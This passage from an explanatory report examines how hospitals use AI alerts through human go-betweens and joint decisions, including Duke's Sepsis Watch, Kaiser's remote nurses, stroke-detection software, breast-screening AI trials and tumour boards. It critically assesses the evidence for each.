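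At Duke, the main disruption was that nurses now had to phone senior emergency department (ED) physicians about a possible diagnosis. The nurses had seldom worked with these physicians and had never seen the patients. Hao (2023), in *How an AI tool for fighting hospital deaths actually worked*, quotes a nurse's first reaction to the plan: "We are going to call ED attendings?"

Some physicians were just as wary. Nurses told Sandhu and colleagues that early on, physicians asked who they were and whether the call was related to a lawsuit. The physicians worried about a malpractice claim if they decided against treatment and the patient then developed sepsis.

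The nurses worked out ways of calling that physicians would accept. They avoided shift changes, opened by asking whether it was a good time, and mentioned something from the chart to show they had read it. They also grouped several patients from the same part of the department into one call. Hao writes that they made only one such call a day, which would be hard to reconcile with a three-hour deadline for antibiotics. Sandhu and colleagues describe only an effort to limit the number of calls, which seems more likely.

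Preparation helped too. In the four weeks before the launch, the project team spent nearly a dozen hours a week building relationships between the two groups, and head nurses held pizza parties. In presentations, the team never used the term "artificial intelligence" and described Sepsis Watch as a tool to support doctors and nurses.

Elish and Watkins argue that hospitals undervalue this work because it is hard to see. A project's budget includes the hours engineers spend on a model, but probably not the effort a nurse puts into judging a physician's mood before mentioning a risk score. Elish also co-authored the paper by Sendak and colleagues, so she was not a complete outsider, though her findings reflect poorly on a purely technical account of the project.

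Nurses also told Sandhu and colleagues that they enjoyed the detective work, and one preferred it to the physical work on the ward. Disagreement between the nurse and the physician is a harder problem. One nurse said that if physicians weren't worried about sepsis, "I don't disagree with them", since they knew the patient and the nurse was only looking at a screen.

That attitude is sensible for someone who hasn't examined the patient, but it means the call delivers a warning without necessarily testing the physician's judgment. Stanford's designers wanted the flag to make it easier for nurses to voice a different view. At Duke, the nurses were calling physicians, who rank above them, and they made the calls acceptable partly by not arguing.

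### Whether Sepsis Watch has helped patients

Nearly eight years after the launch, Duke doesn't seem to have published a peer-reviewed study of how Sepsis Watch affected patients. Readers can easily get the opposite impression. For example, the review *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* states that the system improved treatment and gives compliance figures of 62.16% for antibiotics and 89.83% for blood cultures, but notes in the same sentence that these figures are from before the system was introduced.

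Sendak and colleagues took their baseline figures from 1,377 patients who developed sepsis in the department between March and August 2018. About 51% received all three of the three-hour items on time, and 8.9% died in hospital. The researchers state that they have no data on clinical impact.

Duke planned to measure the impact. Its trial registration, *Implementation and Evaluations of Sepsis Watch*, records 32,003 adults over eight months ending in July 2019. The primary outcome was completion of the treatment bundle, and secondary outcomes included deaths, intensive care and length of stay. Duke also planned to count antibiotic use, which would show whether the calls led to unnecessary treatment.

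The trial had no control group. The researchers considered randomisation, but they had trained a small group of nurses intensively and feared that these nurses' habits would also affect the care of control patients. Instead, they compared the trial with the period before the launch.

The Duke Institute for Health Innovation, which led the project, says the hospital doubled its compliance with the three-hour bundle, as reported to the federal agency that runs Medicare. The institute's *Sepsis Watch™* compares compliance during the pilot with the average for the previous two years.

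This must be a different measure from the one in the baseline table, since a rate of 51% can't double. The improvement may well be real, but Duke had a strong reason to improve with or without a model, because the agency was moving towards publishing hospitals' scores when the project began. Better compliance also doesn't guarantee fewer deaths.

HIMSS, an American health technology association, credits Sepsis Watch with a 31% reduction in sepsis mortality. It makes the claim on a page promoting its own rating scheme for hospital software and gives no study design, dates or comparison group. A hospital that looks harder for sepsis will also find milder cases, which can lower mortality among sepsis patients even if their care hasn't improved.

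The baseline data include 122 deaths among 1,377 patients. If staff had identified about 620 more patients with mild sepsis, all of whom survived, the death rate would have fallen by 31% even though no more patients had been saved. There is no evidence that this happened at Duke, but a credible study would have to rule it out.

Elish and Watkins wondered whether any improvement came from the nurses' calls, which kept sepsis on physicians' minds, rather than from the app's alerts, according to *Repairing Innovation*, Royer's (2020) summary of their study. One physician told Sandhu and colleagues about imagining the Sepsis Watch team looking down from upstairs, and thought this had made the department more vigilant. If so, the calls could have helped even patients the model missed.

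Researchers have since confirmed that the model itself works elsewhere. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 205,005 past visits to four emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system. The area under the curve ranged from 0.906 to 0.960. A second measure, which roughly averages precision over different levels of recall, was only 0.177 to 0.252. So the model ranks patients well, but because sepsis is uncommon, it would often give more false alarms than correct warnings. The test used old records and involved no phone calls, so it doesn't show how well the nurses' part of the system would transfer.

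### Kaiser Permanente's remote nurses

The strongest outcome evidence for a go-between comes from the Advance Alert Monitor at Kaiser Permanente in Northern California. Every hour, its model estimates whether a ward patient is likely to deteriorate within the next 12 hours. Nurses at a remote centre receive the alerts for many hospitals, so ward staff don't have to deal with them on their screens. A remote nurse reviews the chart and, if necessary, calls a rapid response nurse at the patient's hospital. That nurse examines the patient and talks to the physician, who decides on treatment.

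Kaiser uses two go-betweens, one who filters alerts and one who can go to the bedside. The first can gain experience with the model because a small team receives the alerts from many hospitals. The second already works with the local physicians, so fewer calls have to start with an introduction.

Escobar, Liu and colleagues (2020) evaluated the programme in *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration*. Kaiser introduced it at 19 hospitals one after another between August 2016 and February 2019. The researchers compared 15,487 hospital stays in which a patient's score reached the alert threshold after the launch with 28,462 in which it did so before the launch. After adjustment for differences between the patients, the risk of dying within 30 days of reaching the threshold was 16% lower with the programme (relative risk 0.84, 95% confidence interval 0.78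 to 0.90).

This design is better than a simple before-and-after comparison. Both groups contain patients the model flagged as high-risk, and the hospitals started at different times, which makes it easier to separate the programme's effect from a general improvement across Kaiser. The interval also excludes no effect by a wide margin.

However, the researchers did not randomise the hospitals, and a hospital may improve in other ways around the time it launches a programme. As at Stanford, they also tested the programme only as a whole, so the study doesn't show whether sending the same alerts directly to the wards would have saved as many lives.

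### Go-betweens who are already at the bedside

COMPOSER, the sepsis model in San Diego, alerts an emergency nurse instead of a remote one, so the nurse can look at the patient before contacting the physician. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* covers 6,217 patients with sepsis at two emergency departments between January 2021 and April 2023. Besides the 1.9-point fall in deaths already mentioned, the study found that compliance with the sepsis bundle was 5.0 percentage points higher after the alert went live, and that patients had less organ damage 72 hours after sepsis began.

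The researchers used data from before the launch to forecast what would have happened without the alert, and took the gap between the forecast and the actual figures as the alert's effect. They adjusted for differences between patients. This is more careful than comparing two averages, but other changes at the hospitals could still have contributed to the result.

Nurses reported telling a physician or other prescriber about their concern in about 55% of cases, and those patients received antibiotics sooner. This could plausibly explain the fall in deaths, but it doesn't prove that telling the prescriber sped up treatment. Nurses were probably more likely to raise concerns about the patients who looked sickest, and those patients might have received antibiotics quickly anyway.

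The other 45% are harder to judge. Some nurses may have checked the patient and correctly concluded that the alert was wrong. Others may have been too busy to call, or assumed that the physician already knew.

A go-between can also suit decisions that aren't urgent. BJC HealthCare in St Louis uses person-to-person messages in a programme to encourage conversations about patients' goals of care. The programme has a similar purpose to Stanford's advance care planning, but the prompt is a colleague's message instead of a flag. An hour's delay matters little here, but a tactful explanation may be very important because the patient may be near the end of life.

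Mount Sinai in New York has tried a more expensive go-between for its stepdown patients, who are too sick for an ordinary ward but don't need intensive care. Intensivists, physicians who specialise in intensive care, visit these patients themselves. An intensivist can examine the patient and discuss treatment with the responsible physician as an equal, which removes much of the difficulty that Duke's nurses faced. But intensivists' time is scarce, and their other patients are the sickest in the hospital.

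### Duke's newer deterioration alerts

At Duke, the people who relay warnings now work closer to the patient. In April 2026, the Duke Institute for Health Innovation published an update on a new model that predicts whether stepdown and intermediate-care patients will deteriorate within 12 hours. The software updates each prediction every 20 minutes. If the risk is above the threshold, it pages a nurse and then sends no more pages about that patient for six hours.

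The system went live at Duke University Hospital in May 2025. By mid-April 2026 it had sent 3,966 pages about 1,437 hospital stays, nearly three per stay. Duke gives the rate as 8.7 pages a day, but the totals imply an average of about 12 since launch. The lower figure may describe recent months, after Duke lengthened the pause between pages from four hours to six and stopped sending pages about patients on comfort care.

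Duke Raleigh Hospital joined in January 2026. There, a rounding nurse reads the chart, then briefly examines the patient. If the patient is actively deteriorating, the nurse calls the rapid response team and huddles with the attending physician. If the nurse is concerned but the patient is not actively deteriorating, the nurse tells the patient's own nurse and the physician on call. In both cases, the rounding nurse writes a note in the EHR and checks on the patient over the next 24 hours.

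This comes closer to a shared coordination tool than Sepsis Watch did, because the go-between has seen the patient and the most serious cases lead to a joint discussion. But the page gives only the patient, the bed, the time and the words "HIGH risk". Duke now plans to add signs of what might be wrong. Nurses at both hospitals are interested in this extra context, much as the physicians who took calls about Sepsis Watch had been.

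Duke Regional Hospital planned to start in spring 2026. From January to March the software logged 119 alerts there, and staff compared them with actual emergencies to set thresholds that the local nurses could handle. Two Duke hospitals with the same model may therefore use different thresholds for high risk, which is sensible if one has fewer nurses to respond.

Duke has not yet reported results for patients. It hopes to reduce deaths, transfers to intensive care and rapid response calls. The number of calls will be difficult to interpret, because nurses following the Raleigh procedure make one when a patient is deteriorating, so a successful programme could lead to more of them.

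### What a second filter gains and loses

The programmes differ mainly in who receives the warning and whether that person can examine the patient:

| Programme | First recipient | Contact with the patient | Evidence on patients' outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis Watch | Rapid response nurse | Chart and phone only | No peer-reviewed results apparent |
| Advance Alert Monitor | Nurse at a remote centre | A second nurse goes to the bedside | 16% lower risk of death; staggered introduction, not randomised |
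| COMPOSER | Emergency nurse | Direct | Sepsis deaths down 1.9 points; before-and-after study |
| Duke Raleigh's deterioration alert | Rounding nurse | Brief examination | None yet |

We can use the invented group of 1,000 patients from the start to see how a go-between changes the warnings. At a threshold of 65, the model flags 25 patients, of whom 5 deteriorate and 20 stay well, and misses another 20 who deteriorate. Suppose a nurse reviews the flags and passes on 4 of the 5 real cases and 8 of the 20 false alarms.

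The physician now receives 12 calls instead of 25 alerts, and precision rises from 20% to 33%. Recall falls from 20% to 16%, because the nurse didn't call about one flagged patient who later deteriorated. A nurse who reviews only flagged patients can't raise recall, because the patients the model missed aren't among them. Duke's sepsis nurses could in principle raise it, because their app lists every patient in the department.

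This is worthwhile only if the nurse's judgment adds something. If the nurse picked 12 flags at random, precision would stay at 20% on average and recall would fall to about 10%. The physician would be interrupted less often but would also miss half of the useful warnings. Nurses told Sandhu and colleagues of a related worry, that a colleague unfamiliar with sepsis might simply follow the model. Such a nurse would pass on every warning and add only a delay.

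Fewer interruptions may not mean less disruption if they come by phone instead of on a screen. Emergency physicians said they often ignored on-screen alerts but paid attention to a person immediately, and one compared the nurse to an air traffic controller. Another called every phone call "completely disruptive", especially when it brought nothing new. The physician then had to find the junior doctors and nurses in a busy department to pass the information on. In response, Duke stopped requiring a call when the physician had clearly ruled out sepsis or already started treatment, which probably removed the least useful calls at little risk.

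The costs are easier to overlook because they fall on different people. Sendak and colleagues estimated that building and introducing Sepsis Watch took about 8,000 hours of staff time, not counting students and trainees. Someone then has to watch the tablet on every shift, which is expensive for a small hospital. Kaiser can spread that expense over many hospitals, but a hospital on its own may do better with COMPOSER's approach, provided that alerts are rare enough for nurses to handle while caring for their patients.

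## Scans: alerting a whole team and settling disagreements between readers

Kaiser's remote nurses and Duke's rapid response nurses reduce the number of people who see a model's warning. Stroke software instead sends the same alert to every specialist the patient may need. Breast-screening programmes use AI to choose which scans go to a second radiologist or get a second look. Both the stroke and breast-screening tools seem to have spread further than shared tools on hospital wards.

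### One alert for the whole stroke team

In most strokes, a clot blocks an artery that supplies the brain. If the artery is large, a specialist can often remove the clot with a thin tube inserted through the groin. This procedure, called a thrombectomy, works better the sooner it starts, but several specialties have to prepare for it. If each waits for a call from the one before, the delays add up.

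*Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times* (Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues, 2023) reports a test of a way to get everyone working at the same time. At four stroke centres in the Houston area, patients with a suspected stroke have a CT scan, followed immediately by a CT angiogram, which shows the arteries. The hospital automatically sends the images to a cloud server, where an algorithm from Viz.ai looks for a blocked large artery. The analysis takes less than five minutes on average, including the transfer. If the algorithm finds a blockage, the stroke team gets an alert on their phones and can open the images and discuss the patient in a secure chat, all in the same app.

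According to *The implementation of an artificial intelligence-based software for large vessel occlusion stroke*, the app can connect emergency physicians, neurologists, radiologists, anaesthetists and the specialists who perform the thrombectomy. The app meets the first part of the working definition of a shared coordination tool because several roles see the same output. Its joint step is weaker because clinicians can discuss the case in the app but don't have to. The chat records what people write, which may not include each specialist's judgment.

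The alert doesn't commit anyone to treatment. The usual reading of the scan continues in parallel, and the app's compressed images are not meant for diagnosis. After a false alarm, the specialists should therefore see that the artery is open and stand down, and the patient continues with ordinary stroke care.

The main drawback of alerting a whole team is that each false alert interrupts several people. Suppose 100 of 1,000 scanned patients have a blocked large artery. If the software correctly flags 90 of them and wrongly flags 45 of the other 900, a third of its alerts are false. If each alert goes to five specialists, the false ones cause 225 needless interruptions. These numbers are invented, and real ones can't be calculated from the Houston trial because it included only patients who went on to have a thrombectomy.

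The software also misses blockages, especially in smaller branches. *AI software detection of large vessel occlusion stroke on CT angiography* (2023) reports that it detected 93% of blockages in the first segment of the middle cerebral artery but only 49% in the second. About a fifth of the Houston patients had a blockage in that second segment. If the software performed the same way in Houston, roughly one in ten patients who needed a thrombectomy would have had no alert for this reason alone. Clinicians have to find these blockages when they read the scan as usual, so a team that assumed no alert meant no blockage could lose time.

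### Eleven minutes in Houston

American stroke centres are always trying to shorten the time from arrival to thrombectomy, partly because their certification depends on it. Treatment may therefore get faster with or without a new tool, which makes before-and-after comparisons especially weak evidence here. The study of the multi-specialty app made this kind of comparison over four years at one stroke centre and found faster treatment after July 2020.

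The Houston researchers instead used a stepped-wedge design, a staggered introduction like Kaiser's but in a mostly random order. All four hospitals started without alerts, and the researchers turned them on at one hospital about every six weeks. Only the main academic hospital was assigned its place, going last because it had many trainees to prepare.

The trial ran from January 2021 to February 2022 and included 243 patients, 140 before the alerts and 103 after. The median time from arrival to the start of thrombectomy fell from 100 minutes to 88. Adjusted for age, sex and stroke severity, the reduction was 11.2 minutes (95% confidence interval 4.2 to 18.2).

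That main analysis didn't adjust for the date of treatment, although the study was designed to separate the software's effect from changes over time. When the researchers added the date, the estimate stayed at about 11 minutes, but the interval widened to between half a minute and 22 minutes. So the software probably saved some time, but the amount is quite uncertain.

The effects on patients are even less clear. Deaths fell from 31% to 13%, far more than would be expected from an 11-minute saving. Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues couldn't readily explain the drop, but they point out that fewer patients in the later group had a blocked carotid artery or a serious brain haemorrhage, though either difference could be due to chance.

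After 90 days, 42% of patients in the later group could live independently, compared with 32% in the earlier one, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.47). A 10-point gap among all 243 patients would have given a p-value of about 0.1, so the researchers seem to have had 90-day results for only some of them. The trial can't rule out a worthwhile benefit or a harm. It also found no clear change in length of stay or in how soon patients received clot-dissolving drugs.

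It is also unclear how much of the saving came from AI, because the hospitals received the algorithm, the phone images and the chat together, along with two days of training from the company. Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues suggest that staff may have worked faster partly because their colleagues could now see any delay.

Sharing images may help even without an algorithm. *Effect of Workflow Improvements on Time to Endovascular Thrombectomy* used a Dutch registry of stroke patients to compare hospitals with different procedures. Sharing images through the cloud was associated with an 8-minute shorter wait for thrombectomy (95% confidence interval 3 to 11). Hospitals that share images may be better organised in other ways, so this doesn't prove that the app accounted for most of the effect of the software in Houston. A trial could test this by giving some hospitals the app without the automatic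 alert.

### Lung clots and Medicare's extra payment

Aidoc, another company, sells similar software for pulmonary embolism, a clot in the arteries of the lungs. It checks chest CT scans and notifies clinicians of suspected clots, so they don't have to wait for the scan's turn in the reading queue. In *To pay or not to pay for artificial intelligence applications in radiology*, Lobig, Subramanian and colleagues (2023) summarise the evidence Aidoc gave to Medicare, the American public insurer for older people. The average time to notification was 3.9 minutes with the software and 64.1 minutes without it.

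Aidoc also submitted an unpublished before-and-after comparison. Deaths within 30 days barely changed, from 8.1% to 7.7%, while deaths within 120 days fell from 15.5% to 9.6%. This is an odd pattern for a tool that saves an hour at the start of treatment, so the patients in the two periods may have differed.

Both companies wanted Medicare's new technology add-on payment. Medicare normally pays a hospital a fixed amount for a stay, depending on the diagnosis and treatment, so a hospital that buys new software must cover the cost itself. The add-on is a temporary supplement for technology that is new, is not adequately covered by the fixed payment, and offers a substantial clinical improvement over existing technology. None of these conditions concerns whether a team uses the software together.

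Viz.ai's stroke software, then called ContaCT, qualified from October 2020. The American College of Radiology's notice *CMS Releases Inpatient Final Rule* gives the maximum extra payment as $1,040 per patient. The hospital received 65% of either the software's cost or the amount by which the stay's cost exceeded the fixed payment, whichever was lower. The maximum implies that Medicare put the software's cost at $1,600 per patient. If a stay cost $1,000 more than the fixed payment, the hospital got an extra $650. If it cost less than the fixed payment, the hospital got no extra payment.

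Medicare accepted fairly weak evidence of clinical improvement. In one study, the software notified specialists after 7 minutes on average, compared with 59 minutes for standard reporting. The other study compared patients treated before and after a health system introduced the software. Five days after the stroke, the average score on a standard severity scale was 21.9 for patients treated before the change and 10.8 for those treated after it, a difference that seems too large for faster notification to explain.

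Judging by the later result from Houston, an alert that arrives 51 minutes earlier doesn't make treatment start 51 minutes earlier, perhaps because stroke physicians often look at the scan themselves before the formal report is ready.

Medicare was stricter with two other products. It refused Aidoc's lung software because the studies hadn't compared it with existing ways of prioritising scans, such as the electronic health record. It also refused Rapid ASPECTS, a program that scores brain damage on stroke scans. The maker had shown that the program agreed well with experts and that patients got treatment sooner, but not that they recovered better. Lobig and colleagues, who work for the drug company Bayer and a consultancy, conclude that software for hospital inpatients needs evidence of better outcomes as well as faster decisions.

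The stroke payment was temporary. In *Viz.ai Receives New Technology Add-on Payment Renewal for Stroke AI Software*, the company announced a renewal through the 2022 fiscal year, which ended in September 2022. Lobig and colleagues also give 2022 as the final year.

An add-on payment normally ends once a technology has been on the market for two to three years. Medicare assumes that the ordinary rates reflect the cost by then. Many manufacturers and others asked for more time because hospitals had bought less new technology during the pandemic. Medicare replied in the Federal Register (2022) that the time limit applies no matter how often hospitals have used a product.

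Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues mention Medicare's payment among their reasons for not wanting to withhold the software from any hospital for long. Medicare's decision to pay based on weak evidence may therefore have made better evidence harder to collect.

### Two readers and a panel

Before they had AI, many breast-screening programmes had a procedure for settling disagreements between readers. Two radiologists read each woman's mammograms (X-ray images of the breasts) independently. In Germany, if either finds something suspicious, the case goes to a consensus conference, which both readers attend with at least one head radiologist. If the suspicion remains, the programme recalls the woman for further tests. Other programmes use arbitration, in which another reader or a panel decides.

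*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports how this works at 12 German sites. For every 1,000 women screened, about 118 cases went to a conference, which recalled 42 of the women. Doctors recommended a biopsy for 10 and diagnosed cancer in 6. The conference cleared almost two-thirds of the cases that worried at least one reader. Recalling all of them would have brought back nearly three times as many women.

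AI can enter this process at several points, and the choice determines who can overrule it:

| Role of the AI | Effect of its result | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|
| Triage | Decides whether one or two radiologists read the scan | The radiologists, on recall but not on the number of readers |
| One of two readers | Takes the place of a radiologist | The panel or a further reader, after a disagreement |
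| Third reader | Can send a scan to the panel that both radiologists cleared | The panel |
| Normal tag | Marks a scan as unsuspicious before anyone reads it | Either radiologist |
| Safety net | Warns a radiologist who has just cleared a suspicious scan | The radiologist who receives the warning |

The Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD tested AI both as one of two readers and as a third reader. Eisemann and colleagues report that one radiologist with AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, with 4% fewer recalls. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the three-reader arrangement, in which a high AI score sent a scan to the consensus conference even if neither radiologist had flagged it. The radiologists read the scans without seeing the AI result, so it couldn't influence their first opinion.

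The threshold for flagging a scan as suspicious matters most in these arrangements, because it determines how many extra cases the panel has to discuss. In the British study *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, the developer chose a threshold for each of two screening centres, using 10,000 of the centre's cases, to suit its recall rate. Duke similarly set different alert thresholds for different hospitals, but to match the number of nurses.

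### MASAI: one reader for most women

MASAI, a Swedish trial, used AI software for triage, scoring each examination from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could also use the software to help find suspicious areas.

The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this procedure or to ordinary double reading between April 2021 and December 2022. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* also reports that their reading workload was 44% lower with AI, close to the 50% they would save if no scan had a second reader.

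Recalls rose slightly, if at all, with AI. Among the first 80,033 women, the programme recalled 2.2% of those screened with AI and 2.0% of those screened without it, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning. In both groups, 1.5% of women had a false alarm.

Finding more cancers is useful only if some of them would otherwise have caused harm. One way to check is to count interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next screening. The follow-up paper *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, January 2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).

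The researchers had decided in advance that AI would count as no worse than double reading if it led to at most 20% more interval cancers. The upper end of the confidence interval is 18% more, so AI narrowly met this standard. The trial doesn't establish that AI reduced interval cancers, since a difference this small could easily be due to chance. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* nevertheless has "Fewer missed cancer cases" in its headline.

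Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women but was followed by only 0.2 fewer interval cancers. Many of the additional cancers would presumably have been found at the next screening, and earlier treatment may help those women. Others might never have caused symptoms. The European Cancer Prevention Organization's panel thinks a real benefit is more likely, because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and hadn't reached the lymph nodes. That is reasonable, but results from later screening rounds would be more convincing.

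Gommers and colleagues also found that screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, a statistically significant difference. The increase calls for some caution, because finding more cancers that would never have become dangerous would also raise the detection figure. Specificity, the share of women without cancer who got a clear result, was 98.5% in both groups.

MASAI is a strong result for a hospital that wants to save work, because it removed the second reader for most women and screening performed at least as well. But a software update can change which cancers get a second reader, even if the programme keeps the same rule. In the study of different versions, 87.1% of cancers found at screening scored 10 with the version used in MASAI, compared with 93.5% with a newer version. More than half of interval cancers scored below 10 with both versions.

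### PRAIM: a safety net that one radiologist can reject

The German study by Eisemann and colleagues, called PRAIM, used AI without removing a reader. It covered 461,818 women and 119 radiologists between July 2021 and February 2023. A program from the German company Vara tagged 56.7% of the examinations as normal. Radiologists first read the most suspicious 1.5% without help. If they saw nothing suspicious, the program's safety net showed them a warning and marked the area, and they could then change their assessment or reject the warning.

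The order matters because of automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it. A radiologist who has already formed an opinion is probably less likely to accept the program's result without thinking. By contrast, radiologists see the normal tag in their list before they open the scan. Eisemann and colleagues acknowledge that the tag may exploit automation bias, which could help prevent unnecessary recalls.

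In the AI group, radiologists received 2,233 safety-net warnings and accepted 1,077. They also disagreed with the normal tag often enough to send 8,032 such examinations to a conference. The outcomes were very different:

| | Accepted safety-net warning | Normal tag, but sent to a conference |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 1,077 | 8,032 |
| Women recalled | 541 | 1,905 |
| Cancers found | 204 | 20 |

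About one in five warnings that radiologists accepted led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with one in 400 conferences about examinations the program had tagged as normal. Those conferences made up a quarter of all conferences in the AI group and led to about 1% of its cancer diagnoses. Still, 20 women had their cancer found this way because a radiologist could overrule the program.

Eisemann and colleagues write that the 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed, which may be slightly too strong, because the second radiologist might have noticed some of them. The 1,156 rejected warnings are more worrying for shared decisions. One radiologist could dismiss a warning alone, and the other didn't see it unless he or she also used the AI program. A scan always went to the conference when the two radiologists disagreed, but not when only the software found it suspicious.

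Sending every rejected warning to the conference would fix this. It would have added at most 1,156 cases to the 32,341 already discussed at the AI group's conferences, an increase of less than 4%. Some of the rejected warnings were surely false, and discussing them might lead to unnecessary recalls. The researchers planned to follow these women for two to three years, which should show how many had cancer.

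After adjustment, radiologists using AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without. The rate of conferences was almost the same in both groups, so AI didn't give the panels noticeably more work. However, about 60% of the additional cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that haven't spread beyond the milk ducts. Some of these would never become invasive, so the benefit may be smaller than the increase in detection.

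The adjustment matters a great deal because the study did not randomise the examinations. Radiologists chose whether to use the AI program for each examination, which counted in the AI group if at least one of its two readers used the program. Some radiologists used the AI program to read the scans it had tagged as normal, then switched to their old software for the rest. The researchers had not expected this and had to change their analysis.

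Radiologists switched partly because of the consensus conference. They mark suspicious areas as they read, and the conference can easily show everyone's marks only if they all used the same software. A radiologist who expected to discuss a scan therefore had a reason to use the same program as a colleague, even if that meant reading without AI. The AI program also lacked a useful zoom function for part of the study.

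To adjust for the switching, Eisemann and colleagues gave the most weight to examinations that could easily have ended up in either group. Before this adjustment, the AI group had a higher recall rate (44.5 per 1,000, compared with 38.4), so the finding that AI didn't increase recalls depends entirely on the adjustment. The adjustment passed several checks, including one with a made-up intervention that should have had no effect and apparently had none. But Vara is among the paper's affiliations, and MASAI's random assignment is more trustworthy than any adjustment.

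PRAIM also provides less evidence on workload than MASAI. Radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on examinations tagged normal and 67 seconds on the others, but scans without signs of cancer may be quicker to read anyway. The paper's 56.7% reduction in workload comes from a hypothetical scenario in which nobody reads the examinations tagged normal. Detection would still be 16.7% higher than without AI and recalls 15% lower, but the screening would miss the 20 cancers that radiologists found despite the tag.

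### Why imaging is easier than the ward

In both arrangements, the software checks for something specific, either a blocked artery or a suspicious mammogram, and a positive result leads to a known next step. A deterioration flag is much vaguer because the patient could be getting worse for many reasons, so Stanford's form has to offer a list of possible responses.

Clinicians can also check the software's answer against the image it analysed. A neurologist who gets a stroke alert can open the scan and look at the artery, whereas Duke's nurses couldn't say why a card was red.

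It is also easier to learn from the results of scan readings than from those of ward alerts. A biopsy shows within weeks whether a recall was justified, although a missed cancer may take two years to appear. If a ward patient stays well after a huddle, nobody can tell whether the huddle prevented an emergency or the flag was a false alarm.

The hospitals could also use existing teams. Stroke centres already had specialists on call and a protocol for assembling them, and German screening required a conference. Duke, by contrast, had to introduce nurses to physicians they had seldom worked with.

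AI can also save work in screening, which gives programmes a strong reason to adopt it. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* notes that European guidelines recommend double reading, but several countries struggle to sustain it because they lack experienced breast radiologists. By contrast, a huddle on a ward takes staff time immediately, and any saving comes later, if at all.

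Even in imaging, a joint decision isn't always better than a shared view of the scan. In the Dutch stroke registry, hospitals where either a neurologist or an interventional specialist could approve a thrombectomy started it about 19 minutes sooner than hospitals that required both to approve (95% confidence interval 2 to 29). The estimate is weak because only three hospitals let one specialist decide, but a delay of that size would cancel out the 11 minutes saved in Houston. A breast-screening panel has much more time, because a woman is very unlikely to be harmed by waiting a few days while the panel discusses her mammogram.

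## Case conferences and language models that prepare or join them

A tumour board is a regular meeting at which cancer specialists discuss individual patients and recommend what to do next. It has to choose between treatments, whereas a consensus conference in breast screening decides only whether to recall a woman for further tests. Surgeons, medical oncologists (who treat cancer with drugs), radiation oncologists, radiologists and pathologists usually attend tumour boards, and geneticists sometimes do.

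Tumour boards already meet most of the working definition of a shared coordination tool, lacking only the AI output. People in several roles review the same material and discuss it together, and someone records the recommendation. Developers have tried using AI to prepare the case summary, to propose treatments before or during the discussion, and to check the recommendation afterwards. Most recent attempts use large language models, which are programs trained to process and write text.

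### How a tumour board reaches a recommendation

One of the patient's doctors, or a trained assistant, first writes a short summary of the medical record. *VISTA Architect* (Kiiskinen, Fries and colleagues, 2026) puts this work at 15 to 30 minutes per case for each clinician. Radiologists also have to review the scans, and pathologists the tissue samples. *Demo* (Blondeel, Preston and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of one chest-cancer conference in which radiologists reported a mean preparation time of 82 minutes and pathologists 144, presumably for a whole meeting.

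Tumour boards discuss each case briefly. In *OpenTumorBoard*, Li, Ge and colleagues (2026) transcribed 219 tumour board meetings from YouTube, covering 611 patients. The median case took 17 minutes, with 7 slides and 28 contributions from specialists. Ordinary meetings may well be faster, since a board that publishes its discussions has a reason to explain more.

One of these cases shows why several specialists attend. Someone proposed a second course of radiation to the area where the patient's prostate had been. The radiation oncologist pointed out how much radiation the area had already received, and the board dropped the idea. After 32 contributions to the discussion, the board agreed to monitor the patient and to base the next step on how fast PSA, a blood marker, was rising.

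The conference's conclusion normally goes into the patient's record as a recommendation. The patient is not at the meeting, so the treating doctor discusses the recommendation with them afterwards, and the two may decide on something else.

### Watson for Oncology and a prognosis in the corner of a slide

IBM's Watson for Oncology was the best-known early program for proposing cancer treatments. It sorted the options for a patient into "recommended", "for consideration" and "not recommended". In 2018, Somashekhar and colleagues compared its recommendations with those of the tumour board at a cancer centre in Bengaluru, India, and reported agreement in 93% of 638 breast cancers.

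The figure was generous, partly because it counted the board's choice as a match even if Watson listed it only "for consideration". The board also reconsidered some cases because new treatments had appeared since its original decisions, but only those where it had disagreed with Watson, so the review could only raise the figure. Later in 2018, the news site STAT reported that internal IBM documents described unsafe and incorrect recommendations, and in 2022 IBM sold much of its health-data business.

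In *Unremarkable AI*, Yang, Steinfeld and Zimmerman (2019) tried a much less conspicuous design to support decisions about implanting a ventricular assist device, a pump that takes over part of the heart's work. Senior physicians made these decisions on ward rounds, in hallways and at a weekly team meeting. They were rarely near a computer, so they were unlikely to open a separate program for advice. The designers instead wrote software that generates the meeting's slides from the patient's record and puts a small chart of predicted survival in the top right corner.

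Everyone could ignore the prediction if it matched the team's view, but otherwise they would all see the conflict, and the designers expected the senior physicians to feel obliged to explain their reasoning. A nurse with doubts could point to the chart without claiming to know better than a surgeon. Stanford's designers later had much the same hope for the deterioration flag.

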